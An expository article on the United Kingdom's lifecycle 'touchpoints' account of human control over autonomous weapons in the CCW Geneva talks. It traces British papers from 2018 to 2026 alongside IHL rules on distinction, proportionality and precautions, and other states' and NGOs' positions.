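# Human control across a weapon's lifecycle: the United Kingdom's "touchpoints" account at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

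## The Geneva talks and the law on attacks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms. Much of the discussion is about where human control lies if a weapon picks its own target after launch. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has answered that people exercise control at many points in the weapon's life, from political direction and design to the review after use. Others in the talks locate that control in the judgement a person makes about each attack. The disagreement depends partly on how these weapons work and partly on what the law already requires of someone who orders an attack.

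### How an autonomous weapon finds its target

With an ordinary gun, artillery shell or aircraft bomb, a commander picks a place and a time, having judged that the target will be there. *Target profiles* (2019), published by the NGO Article 36, describes this as applying force to a "where and when" rather than to a "what". Autonomous weapons apply force to a "what". (Article 36 is a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. It shares its name with a treaty provision on new weapons, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.)

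Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy armoured vehicles somewhere along a stretch of road, and has a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. The commander sets the area and the length of time and activates the weapon. Its sensors take heat readings from the ground, and software compares each reading with a stored pattern. If a reading falls within the pattern and the weapon's other conditions are met, the weapon strikes without anyone looking at the reading first. The commander has decided what kind of object the weapon will hit, and roughly where and when, but does not know which vehicle it will be or exactly when it will be hit. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that people can therefore decide to use force further ahead than with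 traditional weapons, so the decision rests on assumptions about what the circumstances will be when the weapon fires.

The stored pattern, called the target profile, is the sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. It only stands in for what the commander wants to hit. A profile based on a hot engine, for example, also fits a civilian lorry. Land mines, which are among the crudest weapons of this kind, have the same gap between profile and target. The NGO Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes under any weight above 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under any weight above 150 kg. The second profile is narrower, but both a school bus and a tank fit it. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon may then miss real targets. If they leave it broad, more depends on where and when people use the weapon. Either way, the commander has to know what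 else fits the profile, which becomes harder as profiles grow more complex. Article 36 thinks future systems could conceivably construct their own profiles, and it would prohibit weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Some autonomous weapons work without it, as the Turkish news outlet Anews notes in a 2026 explainer, and a remotely operated drone is not autonomous if a human operator makes the targeting decisions. The weapon does not have to be lethal either. Official documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but Boulanin and colleagues omit "lethal" because lethality depends on how people use a weapon and because a weapon can cause harm without killing.

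States disagree about how much the definition should cover. Some would confine the talks to complex future systems and call the simpler ones "automatic". Others would include weapons already in service, such as naval mines, certain guided missiles and missile defences. The NGO Article 36 takes the broad view and suspects that some governments prefer the narrow one because they fear a new rule would cover weapons they own. There was no internationally agreed definition when Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2021, but the states in the talks adopted a characterisation in September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

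### The convention and the Group

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which prohibits or restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It does so through separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 states parties, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. If the parties agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons under the CCW, those rules would take the form of a new protocol.

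The international debate began in 2013, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The parties to the CCW held three informal meetings of experts before starting formal talks in 2017 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE, or the Group). Human Rights Watch expected about 80 states at the Group's August 2018 meeting. Outside organisations have also addressed the Group but have no say in its decisions. In 2023 the parties asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The mandate, reproduced in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), requires the Group to do this "by consensus".

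Under consensus, a proposal fails if a single party objects, however many others support it. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. The following month, the CCW's Review Conference gave the Group two more years to develop one, leaving its legal form open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

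The need for consensus probably also affects the wording of the texts that are agreed. Governments that want a treaty and governments that think existing law is enough must both accept each sentence, which favours broad phrases that each side can read in its own way. The NGO Article 36 complained of something similar, describing the Group as busy with "guiding principles" while it avoided the political choices that firmer rules would need. Papers from a single government, such as the British ones, do not bind anyone else, but they can influence what a phrase like "human control" comes to mean.

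In 2019, the states agreed that international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapon systems", but they did not settle what that law requires people to do when the weapon finds the target.

### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. According to the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its rules on attack are mainly in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, with parallel rules in customary law. Customary law matters here because some important military powers never joined the Protocol. An Israeli military speaker, speaking personally at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021), named Israel and the United States as examples. The speaker added that customary law is widely understood to require certain precautions in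 attack, although states disagree on the rule's exact scope.

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A weapon that only defends a position can therefore still carry out an attack. Three rules govern what the attacker may do.

The first is distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object's status can therefore change. A lorry may be a lawful target while it carries ammunition to the front and an unlawful one the next day, even though its engine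 gives off the same heat. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that he or she is. An attack is indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. The Protocol forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for this comparison. The person making it has to know something about the place, such as how many civilian vehicles use the road and at what hours, and about the purpose of the operation, since the advantage of destroying three tanks depends on what the tanks are about to do. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so the quality of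 the judgement depends on how well the attacker can foresee what the weapon will do.

Precautions put the other two into practice. Article 57 of the Protocol requires constant care to spare civilians and places specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. For the commander with the heat-seeking weapon, this could mean choosing a shorter period of operation, an empty stretch of road or a different weapon.

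In Article 57, "those who plan or decide" are people. The NGO Article 36, in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), objects to asking whether an autonomous weapon can "follow the law". It argues that machines do not apply legal rules. A weapon programmed to strike certain heat patterns runs a process, and the commander must take that process into account when judging whether the attack is lawful. However, Article 57 uses the plural and covers planning as well as deciding. It does not require one person to do all of it, or specify how long before the strike the planning may take place.

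Another duty in the same article is hard to apply to this kind of weapon. An attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The text does not say to whom this must become apparent. When a soldier is at the trigger, the soldier is the obvious person, but if a weapon has been searching a road unwatched for six hours, there may be no one to notice that a column of refugees has arrived.

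These rules all apply to attacks, but Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, to the weapon itself. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This legal check, known as a weapon review, takes place before anyone knows where or when a commander will want to use the weapon.

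### How much one attack may cover

An individual attack is a particular use of force that a commander must judge under these rules. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to the talks, Roff and Moyes (2016) accept that one attack can involve many applications of force to many objects. They add that nobody has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms. How close together the objects must be and how long an attack may last are to some extent open questions.

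The Protocol does set one limit for cities, towns, villages and similar concentrations of civilians, where an attacker may not bombard several clearly separate military objectives as if they were one. It gives less guidance for other places. The NGO Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. Treating the strikes as one attack seems reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about the surroundings of each, and at some point the legal assessment has little substance. The NGO concedes that the law alone does not fix that point.

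The definition of "an attack" matters a great deal. If it could mean a week of operations across a province, a single human judgement at the start would cover every strike in it, and an agreement that a human must judge every attack would achieve little. Armed forces distinguish the tactical level (the local fight) from the operational and strategic levels above it, and in Roff and Moyes's view, human judgement has to apply at the tactical level. They worry that autonomous weapons will expand the meaning of "attack" to cover the higher levels.

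### Two answers

Boulanin and colleagues find that IHL gives no general answer on how much people must do and how much they may leave to machines. Much depends on what one takes the law to regulate. If it regulates only effects, armed forces may combine people and machines as they like, provided the results are lawful. If it also requires human beings to make certain evaluations, some tasks have to stay with people however well a machine performs. Boulanin and colleagues leave governments to decide, among other things, how far in advance people may make the legally required evaluations, and whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with one person or several. Delegates to the Group had meanwhile begun to speak of "control by design" and "control in use". In *Article 36 statement on human control to the UN discussions*, Moyes (2019) told them that the first is about how a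 system functions in the abstract. The second recognises that control also depends on context.

One answer is that people must have real and informed control over each individual attack, a standard for which the NGO Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 starts from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have substantial control. It concludes that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that the user must have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. People must also make a timely judgement and be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Much of this depends on work done long before an attack,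 so Roff and Moyes want human control built in before, during and after the use of a weapon. But they hold that orders given at the operational or strategic level cannot substitute for control at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not go on from one attack to the next without a new human order and a new legal judgement. Article 36 left the definition of "meaningful" to negotiation, and says it always intended the phrase to structure the debate, not to conclude it.

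In the British account, human control is the combined result of what people do throughout a weapon's life. Ministers give political direction, and designers and testers determine what the weapon can do and how reliably. Lawyers review it, instructors train the people who will operate it, commanders plan and supervise its use, and afterwards the armed forces examine what happened. Each of these is a touchpoint, a point at which people can direct, limit or check what the weapon will do, and the moment it engages a target is one of many such points. The accompanying standard is "context-appropriate human involvement", under which the type and timing of the human role vary with the weapon, the setting and the use.

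## The British papers from 2018 to 2026

Britain developed its account in two working papers for the Group, a Ministry of Defence policy, a proposal for a manual and a submission to the UN Secretary-General, with some letters and spoken statements in between. These texts differ in standing. The central idea, that people control a weapon at many points in its life, stayed the same from 2018 to 2024, but the vocabulary changed. Britain first spoke of human control, then moved towards human involvement, and in 2024 used both terms in one sentence. It also changed its description of the weapons it says it will never build.

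### The 2018 paper

The government had settled much of its position before the 2018 talks. The Foreign Office wrote in a letter of December 2017 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", and that existing IHL was enough to regulate them. The letter is known through UNA-UK, the British United Nations Association, which quoted it in August 2018 while campaigning for a ban.

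For the Group's meeting that month, Britain submitted a working paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*. Its subtitle refers to human control over the development and targeting cycles. The development cycle takes a weapon from a stated need to a working system. The targeting cycle is the repeating sequence in which armed forces choose objectives, find and assess targets, decide how to strike them and examine the results. Britain thus treated both an engineer who limits what a weapon can do and an officer who picks an objective as contributing to human control.

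According to UNA-UK, the government repeated in the paper that existing law was sufficient for the "design, delivery, operation, regulation and disposal of weapons systems". It also showed some willingness to discuss how states deliver and assure human control. UNA-UK welcomed this willingness and regretted the government's refusal of a treaty. The two positions are consistent. If the law already covers every stage from design to disposal, a state can answer questions about control by describing what it does at each stage, and it has less reason to accept a new rule about the moment of attack.

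The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the British paper as CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.8, but the August papers first circulated in a separate series, where it was almost certainly CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.1. This number is inferred from two other papers, which are both numbered seven higher in the Group's list than in the earlier series. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment, and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) is numbered GGE.2/2018/WP.4 but listed by the Group as WP.11. An Australian paper is WP.6 in Reaching Critical Will's online archive, *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and WP.13 in the Group's list.

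### The word and the diagram

Britain probably did not coin the word "touchpoint", and the half-circle chart known as the sunrise diagram did not begin as a British chart. The chair of the 2018 talks, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, showed delegates a slide of the points at which people and machines interact. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts called it "the Chair's 'sunrise slide'" and reproduced it under the title "Human-machine touchpoints", noting that this version was "updated at the August meeting". An earlier version must therefore have existed before that meeting, for which Britain wrote its paper. UNA-UK, writing the week before the meeting, also described the Group's previous session as concerned with "touchpoints of human-machine interaction", but this is weaker evidence because UNA-UK had already seen the British paper and may have borrowed the word from it. Britain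 could also have suggested the word or the chart to the chair in private.

The chair's slide had four areas: research and development, testing, deployment with command and control, and use. Some delegations, which the Group's report does not name, wanted a stage before these for national policy and a stage after them for assessing what happened. They also discussed adding training to the third area. The final report included all three additions, which probably explains why its list starts at zero.

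Britain acknowledged this source in 2022, when its proposal for a manual, the *Group of Governmental Experts document on the application of International Humanitarian Law*, described its outline as adapted from the sunrise diagram in the Group's 2018 report. The table shows the Group's stages beside the British headings.

| Stage in the Group's 2018 report | British heading in 2022 | What people do there |
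|---|---|---|
| 0. Political direction before development | Political control: national policies and direction | Politicians, officials and military leaders decide whether and why they want autonomy in weapons |
| 1. Research and development | Research and development | Project teams set requirements; engineers write the software and build the controls |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Testing and evaluation | Testers assess how the weapon performs in its intended setting and against legal and technical requirements |
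| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Training and planning for use; Article 36 weapon reviews | Instructors prepare operators, staff draft rules of engagement, and lawyers review the weapon |
| 4. Use and abort | Deployment and use | Commanders and operators use the weapon within set limits, and decide when to stop it |
| 5. Post-use assessment | Analysis | The armed forces assess the damage and whether the weapon worked as intended |

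The two columns do not match exactly. Britain gave the weapon review its own heading, between training and deployment, while some delegations in 2018 had treated it as part of research and development. Britain also grouped planning with training, and deployment with use.

Boardman and McNeish instead credit the sunrise diagram to Britain's expert paper of 2020. They reproduce it in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a 2024 paper from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. Both attributions can be right, because the chair's slide came first and the chart in the Dstl paper is a fuller British version of it. The chart's inner layer has the six stages, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer one shows wider influences such as regulation and standards.

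Boardman and McNeish explain that the chart is meant to show how many people contribute to control, at different times and with different degrees of influence. Their caption describes touchpoints as places where people can exert control "or enable" it. An engineer who builds a timer into a weapon enables a commander to limit an attack to two hours, but the attack is not limited until the commander sets the timer. An engineer who fixes the target profile has already determined something about every later strike. Both engineers appear at the same place on the chart, because it shows where people can act on a weapon but not how much their actions determine about an attack.

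### From an expert paper to a policy

In 2020 Britain gave the Group an expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, with the warning that it "should not be read as a formal representation of UK policy". The British arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots responded that November in a letter to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace (Article 36, *Letter to the UK government*, 2020). The campaigners agreed with the paper's two main reasons for keeping human control, "assigning responsibility and preserving dignity".

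Neither reason depends on how accurate a weapon is. Even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, someone would still have to answer for its use, and there would still be an objection to leaving a person's death to a process. But the two reasons seem to support human control at different stages of the lifecycle. Responsibility can lie with a minister, a designer or a commander. If dignity requires that a human being has considered the use of force against a person, control matters more during the attack itself, since nobody can consider that person at the design stage.

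The expert paper also claimed "humanitarian benefits" from "automating some tasks within the targeting process". The campaigners asked for examples and worried that the British approach might concentrate control in the early stages of a weapon's life. They also asked whether policy had changed, because the head of the armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, had told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots.

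The Ministry of Defence (2021) replied in January that there had been "no change". It said British weapons would "always be under human control" and none would be capable of attacking targets without it. The ministry also said it was crucial to assess how humans and machines interact across a weapon's lifecycle, from development to end use. It wanted states to exchange good practice and map it against the stages of that lifecycle.

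It is unclear how these two commitments relate. If a commander must have control over the weapon as it operates, with work at earlier stages supporting that control, the promise about attacks rules out a good deal. It rules out much less if the earlier work can itself count as the control under which an attack takes place, because every weapon has designers and testers. British delegates had sometimes been more concrete. Moyes (2020) noted in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response* that they had told the Group that people could exert control by limiting a weapon's target profiles, its area and duration of operation, and the number of times it applies force.

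Human involvement across a weapon's lifecycle became part of formal policy in June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its approach to artificial intelligence in defence. The paper's central passage on weapons, which Boardman and McNeish quote, commits Britain to opposing systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

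This sentence can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, a weapon is unacceptable if appropriate human involvement is missing at any stage, so good design could not make up for a lack of involvement in use. On the weaker reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if such involvement is missing at every stage, and it is hard to imagine such a weapon. The stricter reading is more natural, and it fits another sentence in the policy, which calls the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes "essential". However, "context-appropriate" makes even this reading less strict, since officials may decide that very little involvement is appropriate at a particular stage. Article 36 regretted that the policy did not mention control over duration and area, or human understanding of target profiles, which are the kinds of limits that would show how much involvement a given context requires.

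In September 2022 a defence minister, Goldie (2022), said in *Autonomous Weapons*, a written answer to Parliament, that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to put the policy into effect. That work would include "further elaboration" of the idea of context-appropriate human involvement.

### A manual organised by stage

By then Britain had asked the Group to take on much of the same work. In a proposal of 8 August 2022, it called for an authoritative document or manual that would explain how IHL applies to these weapons and collect agreed good practice. It named as models the Montreux Document on private military companies, the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations and the San Remo Manual on war at sea. All three set out how existing law applies to a particular field, which fits Britain's view that the law is already sufficient and needs only to be applied.

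The outline opens with a statement of purpose and closes with a section on human-machine interaction, a subject that was to run through the whole manual. Of the eight headings in between, one introduces IHL and the other seven are the British headings in the table above. Under these the United Kingdom mostly listed questions, such as whether an end user could understand the concept for the weapon's use, what rate of failure in tests is acceptable, and whether a system that goes on learning after deployment needs another legal review. Britain deliberately left the answers to the states in the Group, and described the outline as a "handrail" for their discussions.

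The last of the ten questions under "Deployment and use" is the one that most divides the talks, namely where human control must be present or absent and what degree of it is necessary. The proposal shows how Britain would organise an answer but does not give one. A manual on these lines could also have left the question open permanently, because Britain suggested that where states could not agree, the document could simply collect their different practices, provided that each was designed to enable compliance with IHL.

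The introductory section on the law is much firmer. Britain wrote there that distinction requires the ability "to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement". For proportionality, the person deciding to attack must understand the context and object of the attack before anyone can assess whether it is lawful. An autonomous system may help planners and commanders take precautions, but the obligation to take them "cannot be divested onto the system".

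These judgements concern a particular attack, and designers and testers cannot appreciate the context of an attack that nobody has planned yet. This part of the proposal is therefore closer to the position of the NGO Article 36 than the lifecycle headings suggest. It is compatible with the lifecycle part if the earlier stages are meant to enable the person who decides on the attack to judge it properly. Britain seems to have intended something like this, because it listed the same question under both development and testing: "How is accountability at the point of use being considered?" But, like Article 57 of the Protocol, the proposal does not say how long before the strike that person may make the judgement.

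Britain also wanted to divide ethical questions by stage. It argued that concerns about research methods are entirely different from concerns about command accountability, and that ethics becomes an "intangible catch-all" if such concerns are not separated. Separating them is practical because a project team can act on a specific concern about its training data. But some objections do not belong to any stage. Even excellent practice in design, testing and training would not answer someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to select a human being as a target.

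Britain preferred to have groups of volunteer states do the drafting, perhaps one for each heading, and report to the full Group. It also suggested an independent panel of perhaps 15 to 20 legal, technical, academic and industry experts. The Group would still have had to agree the text by consensus.

### The 2024 submission

The United Kingdom made its most complete statement in 2024, after the General Assembly had asked for states' views for a report by the UN Secretary-General. Its *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* cited the government's 2018 and 2020 papers as descriptions of its lifecycle approach, without repeating the warning attached to the expert paper. The general approach now had the government's formal backing, although this did not make every argument in the expert paper government policy.

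The submission is clearer than the earlier texts about how the stages connect. Authorised, qualified and experienced people must exercise judgement "at numerous points throughout the system lifecycle" to influence, direct or limit what the system does. Developers work to a specification, which must allow the user to rely on the weapon in a way that supports accountability. Technical standards, a considered division of tasks between people and machines, acceptance tests, field tests and training must then show that the user can do so.

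This process continues after a weapon enters service. The United Kingdom included later changes to the system, its context of use and its intended operating environment, along with arrangements for feedback and reporting. This adds to the simple half-circle, in which the stages run from left to right and stop. Suppose the armed forces tested the heat-seeking weapon in a desert and then want to use it near a town. The evidence about what else fits its target profile would be different there, so on the British account someone has to review it again.

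Britain said that once the weapon is deployed, accountability lies with trained operators and with commanders at every level, and it denied that the lifecycle approach shifts accountability to developers. It still held that IHL has no gap on autonomy and that the CCW, with its consensus rule, is the right place for the talks. It still wanted its manual, and now also supported a set of "Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems". The submission predates the characterisation that states adopted in September 2026 and the Review Conference that November, so it shows Britain's position only before those events.

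Britain's description of the weapons it rejects had also changed. In 2020 the campaigners quoted a statement from military doctrine that the ministry did not intend to develop systems that work "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". In 2024 Britain said it did not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems", did not intend to develop them, and thought no state should. It said it meant weapons that operate "without context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability.

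The older wording at least specified that the missing human was one in the chain of command. Under the newer wording, whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on a judgement about what human involvement its context requires. This is consistent with a general British reluctance to concentrate on definitions, which the United Kingdom's 2023 statement *Characterization of LAWS* says risk "drawing arbitrary lines". But the newer wording also means that the British promise does not cover autonomous weapons in the ordinary sense. Britain could own the heat-seeking weapon and keep its promise, as long as it considered the human involvement appropriate.

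The second half of the description adds little, because Britain also maintains that human responsibility for using a system cannot be removed, whatever its level of autonomy. If that is legally correct, no weapon can operate outside human responsibility, and Britain's promise not to build one rules nothing out. The phrase would mean more if it referred to weapons for which nobody could be held to account in practice.

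### Control, involvement and governance

The change of vocabulary is easiest to see in a pair of sentences that British officials used, with alterations, in three successive years. The first is about what the armed forces must be able to explain clearly, and the second is about what may vary with the context. Boardman and McNeish quote the 2022 version from the ministry's policy. The United Kingdom repeated it almost word for word in a statement on responsibility that it made to the Group in 2023, and reworked it for the 2024 submission.

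| Text | What must be clear | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence policy, 2022 | "the means by which human control is exercised" | "the level of human control" |
| Statement to the Group, 2023 | "the means by which human control is exercised" | "the level of human involvement" |
| Submission to the Secretary-General, 2024 | "how governance is exercised" | "The nature of human involvement" |

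The change from "control" to "involvement" may have an innocent explanation. "Control" suggests directly operating a weapon, which describes an operator's role better than a minister's or a test engineer's, while "involvement" covers all of them. Boardman and McNeish also report that a number of states in the Group thought "meaningful human control" too ambiguous for law or policy, and they list many alternatives from the debate. A government that wanted agreement might well have chosen a looser term. The 2022 policy already used both words, so this was not a sudden change of doctrine.

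Even so, people can be involved with a weapon without controlling it. Boardman and McNeish describe "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy requirement and have little or no power over what the system does. An operator who has two seconds to approve a strike and no independent view of the target is involved but has little control. The same is true of a tester who reports a fault that nobody corrects. If the standard required only involvement, a long list of touchpoints could meet it even if nobody could change the outcome.

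In its 2024 submission, Britain wrote that human involvement "must result in meaningful human control". This is the most significant sentence in the later texts because it makes control the test of whether human involvement has worked. Britain also adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", which the NGO Article 36 had introduced to the debate.

But the sentence goes on to define enough control as an amount "sufficient to satisfy our policies, ethical principles and obligations under IHL". Unlike the NGO's standard, which is control over individual attacks, Britain's does not mention attacks. Two of its three measures are British documents that the government can revise, and the states in the Group dispute what the third, IHL, requires for autonomous weapons. The submission does require human involvement in both "the development and use" of every weapon, so careful design alone would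 not be enough. The British texts do not specify how much one attack may cover, so they leave open whether "use" means a judgement about each attack or a decision to send out a weapon that may then carry out several.

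## Other states' papers and the Group's shared texts

Britain was not the only government to tell the Group in August 2018 that people shape a weapon's behaviour long before anyone uses it. "Life cycle" has since become a common term in the Group. States still disagree about whether work at the earlier stages is itself a form of control or only helps the person who decides on an attack to exercise control.

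### The August 2018 papers

The American paper takes a similar approach to the British one. It recommends considering "all the touch points of human-machine interaction" together. For example, a fault that appears in use might need a solution from a research laboratory, and new rules of engagement might solve a problem that appears in development. The paper credits its list of touch points to the chair's summary of the April talks, which is further evidence that Britain did not coin the term.

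For the United States, the purpose of the earlier stages was to support the judgement of the people who would use the weapon. A Department of Defense directive, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. "Appropriate" is as flexible here as "context-appropriate" is in the British texts. The United States thought less human involvement might be better in some missile defences, where a machine can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner.

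The American paper also covers the time between the decision and the strike, which the British texts leave open. Under the directive, an attack on an authorised target can still be "unintended" if the facts change significantly after the authorisation, for instance because of a negotiated cease-fire. A weapon must therefore complete its engagements within a time that fits the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or request human input. This limits how out of date a judgement may become, but the limit depends on the commander's intentions, so a week-long search would fall within it if the commander intended one.

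The two governments differed over the word "control", which the United States thought obscured the real difficulties. It argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by reflexively pressing a button whenever the weapon recommended a strike. Conversely, a machine that takes control away may serve human intentions better. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

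The NGO Article 36 uses much the same example of a person pressing a button, but concludes that such a person lacks substantial control. The dispute is therefore partly about words, but it also has some substance because "control" suggests continuing power over the weapon, whereas a commander can exercise judgement once and then release it.

In a joint paper on categorising these weapons, Estonia and Finland located control in the final human interaction before the weapon delivers force. On this view, design and testing may improve that last decision but cannot replace it. But nobody has to be present at the moment of impact. For the heat-seeking weapon in the earlier example, the final interaction could be activation, hours before the weapon finds a vehicle.

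Other papers in Reaching Critical Will's archive took a wide range of approaches. France's paper had almost the same title as the American one, covering development, deployment and use. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### From responsibility to interaction

The Group's 2018 report first applied the life cycle to responsibility, stating that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons and that states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". A year later, the states added guiding principle (c), which provides that human-machine interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages of the life cycle" and should ensure that the potential use of the weapon complies with IHL. How much interaction is needed depends on several factors, including the operational context.

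Principle (c) covers the stages before use and use itself, but it imposes no duty at any particular stage. Britain could read it as support for the lifecycle account. Estonia and Finland could accept it too, since the final human interaction is also a stage of the lifecycle. In 2020, the Group's chair compiled a commonalities paper, which set out where states' written commentaries on the principles overlapped but did not create a duty at any stage.

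### The rolling text

The Group began to draft more specific provisions in 2024, when its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and given states further obligations before a weapon's potential use and throughout its life cycle.

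The wording later became "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but its meaning remained uncertain. In 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people always had to exercise this judgement and control while a weapon was selecting and engaging targets, or whether in some situations they could do so indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces these questions, which set out the central disagreement that the wording leaves unresolved.

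The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* welcomed a "growing convergence" around the phrase. The United States objected that year that the phrase was neither settled nor required by IHL. The chair then moved it from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. This met part of the objection, because the draft no longer presented the standard as existing law. But it also gave governments that accept only existing law a reason to resist the standard as new.

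In the resulting draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the same part placed a firm duty on states at the stages before use. They had to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used in compliance with IHL. Testing came under a separate part, which opened with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". This opening suggested that states would be promising good practice at these stages beyond what the law required. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the international campaign, asked the Group to delete those words because the campaign wanted a legally binding text.

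By July 2026 the draft was more detailed. It listed four measures to implement human judgement and control, and it required testing in realistic and variable environments. It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the life-cycle requirements essential "to ensuring that human control is meaningful". So the ICRC, which wants strict limits on individual attacks, also wants duties at the earlier stages, as a condition of control when a weapon is used.

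The ICRC regretted that the July draft had dropped earlier versions' restriction of autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The status of such objects is much less likely to change before a strike than that of a lorry or a bus. The restriction matters for the lifecycle account because early decisions about these targets are safer. A designer who limits a target profile to tanks relies less on circumstances that only a commander can know, although the commander must still consider any civilians nearby.

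### "Control and human judgement"

During the Group's last week, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" applies only to judgement, whereas before it naturally applied to both nouns. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic, unofficial transcript, shows why delegates cared about this.

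Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". In its view, people might exercise judgement through design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate, without supervising the weapon throughout. Greece preferred the original but could accept the new order because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercised the control.

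Britain also supported the new order, arguing that "human mechanisms of control are only one facet of the broader set of controls". It warned the Group against focusing too narrowly on responsibility "at a single point in the lifecycle". It also argued that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to judge expected effects and military advantage, and that measures of control put those judgements into practice through the way armed forces operate and the capabilities they use.

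This version of the lifecycle account is more precise than the earlier ones because it distinguishes the person who makes a judgement from the means of carrying it out. A timer can control a weapon, but it carries out a commander's judgement only if the commander chose the setting for that particular attack, or at least knew and accepted it. If an engineer chose the setting years earlier and nobody reconsidered it, the weapon is under control in a technical sense, but the setting does not reflect anyone's assessment of the attack.

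The ICRC's position was closer to Britain's than the argument over word order suggests. It told the Group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Canada likewise accepted direct or indirect control, exercised before or during an attack. None of the three required someone to watch the weapon constantly. But the ICRC tied control to a specific attack, whereas Britain stressed controls that operate across many attacks.

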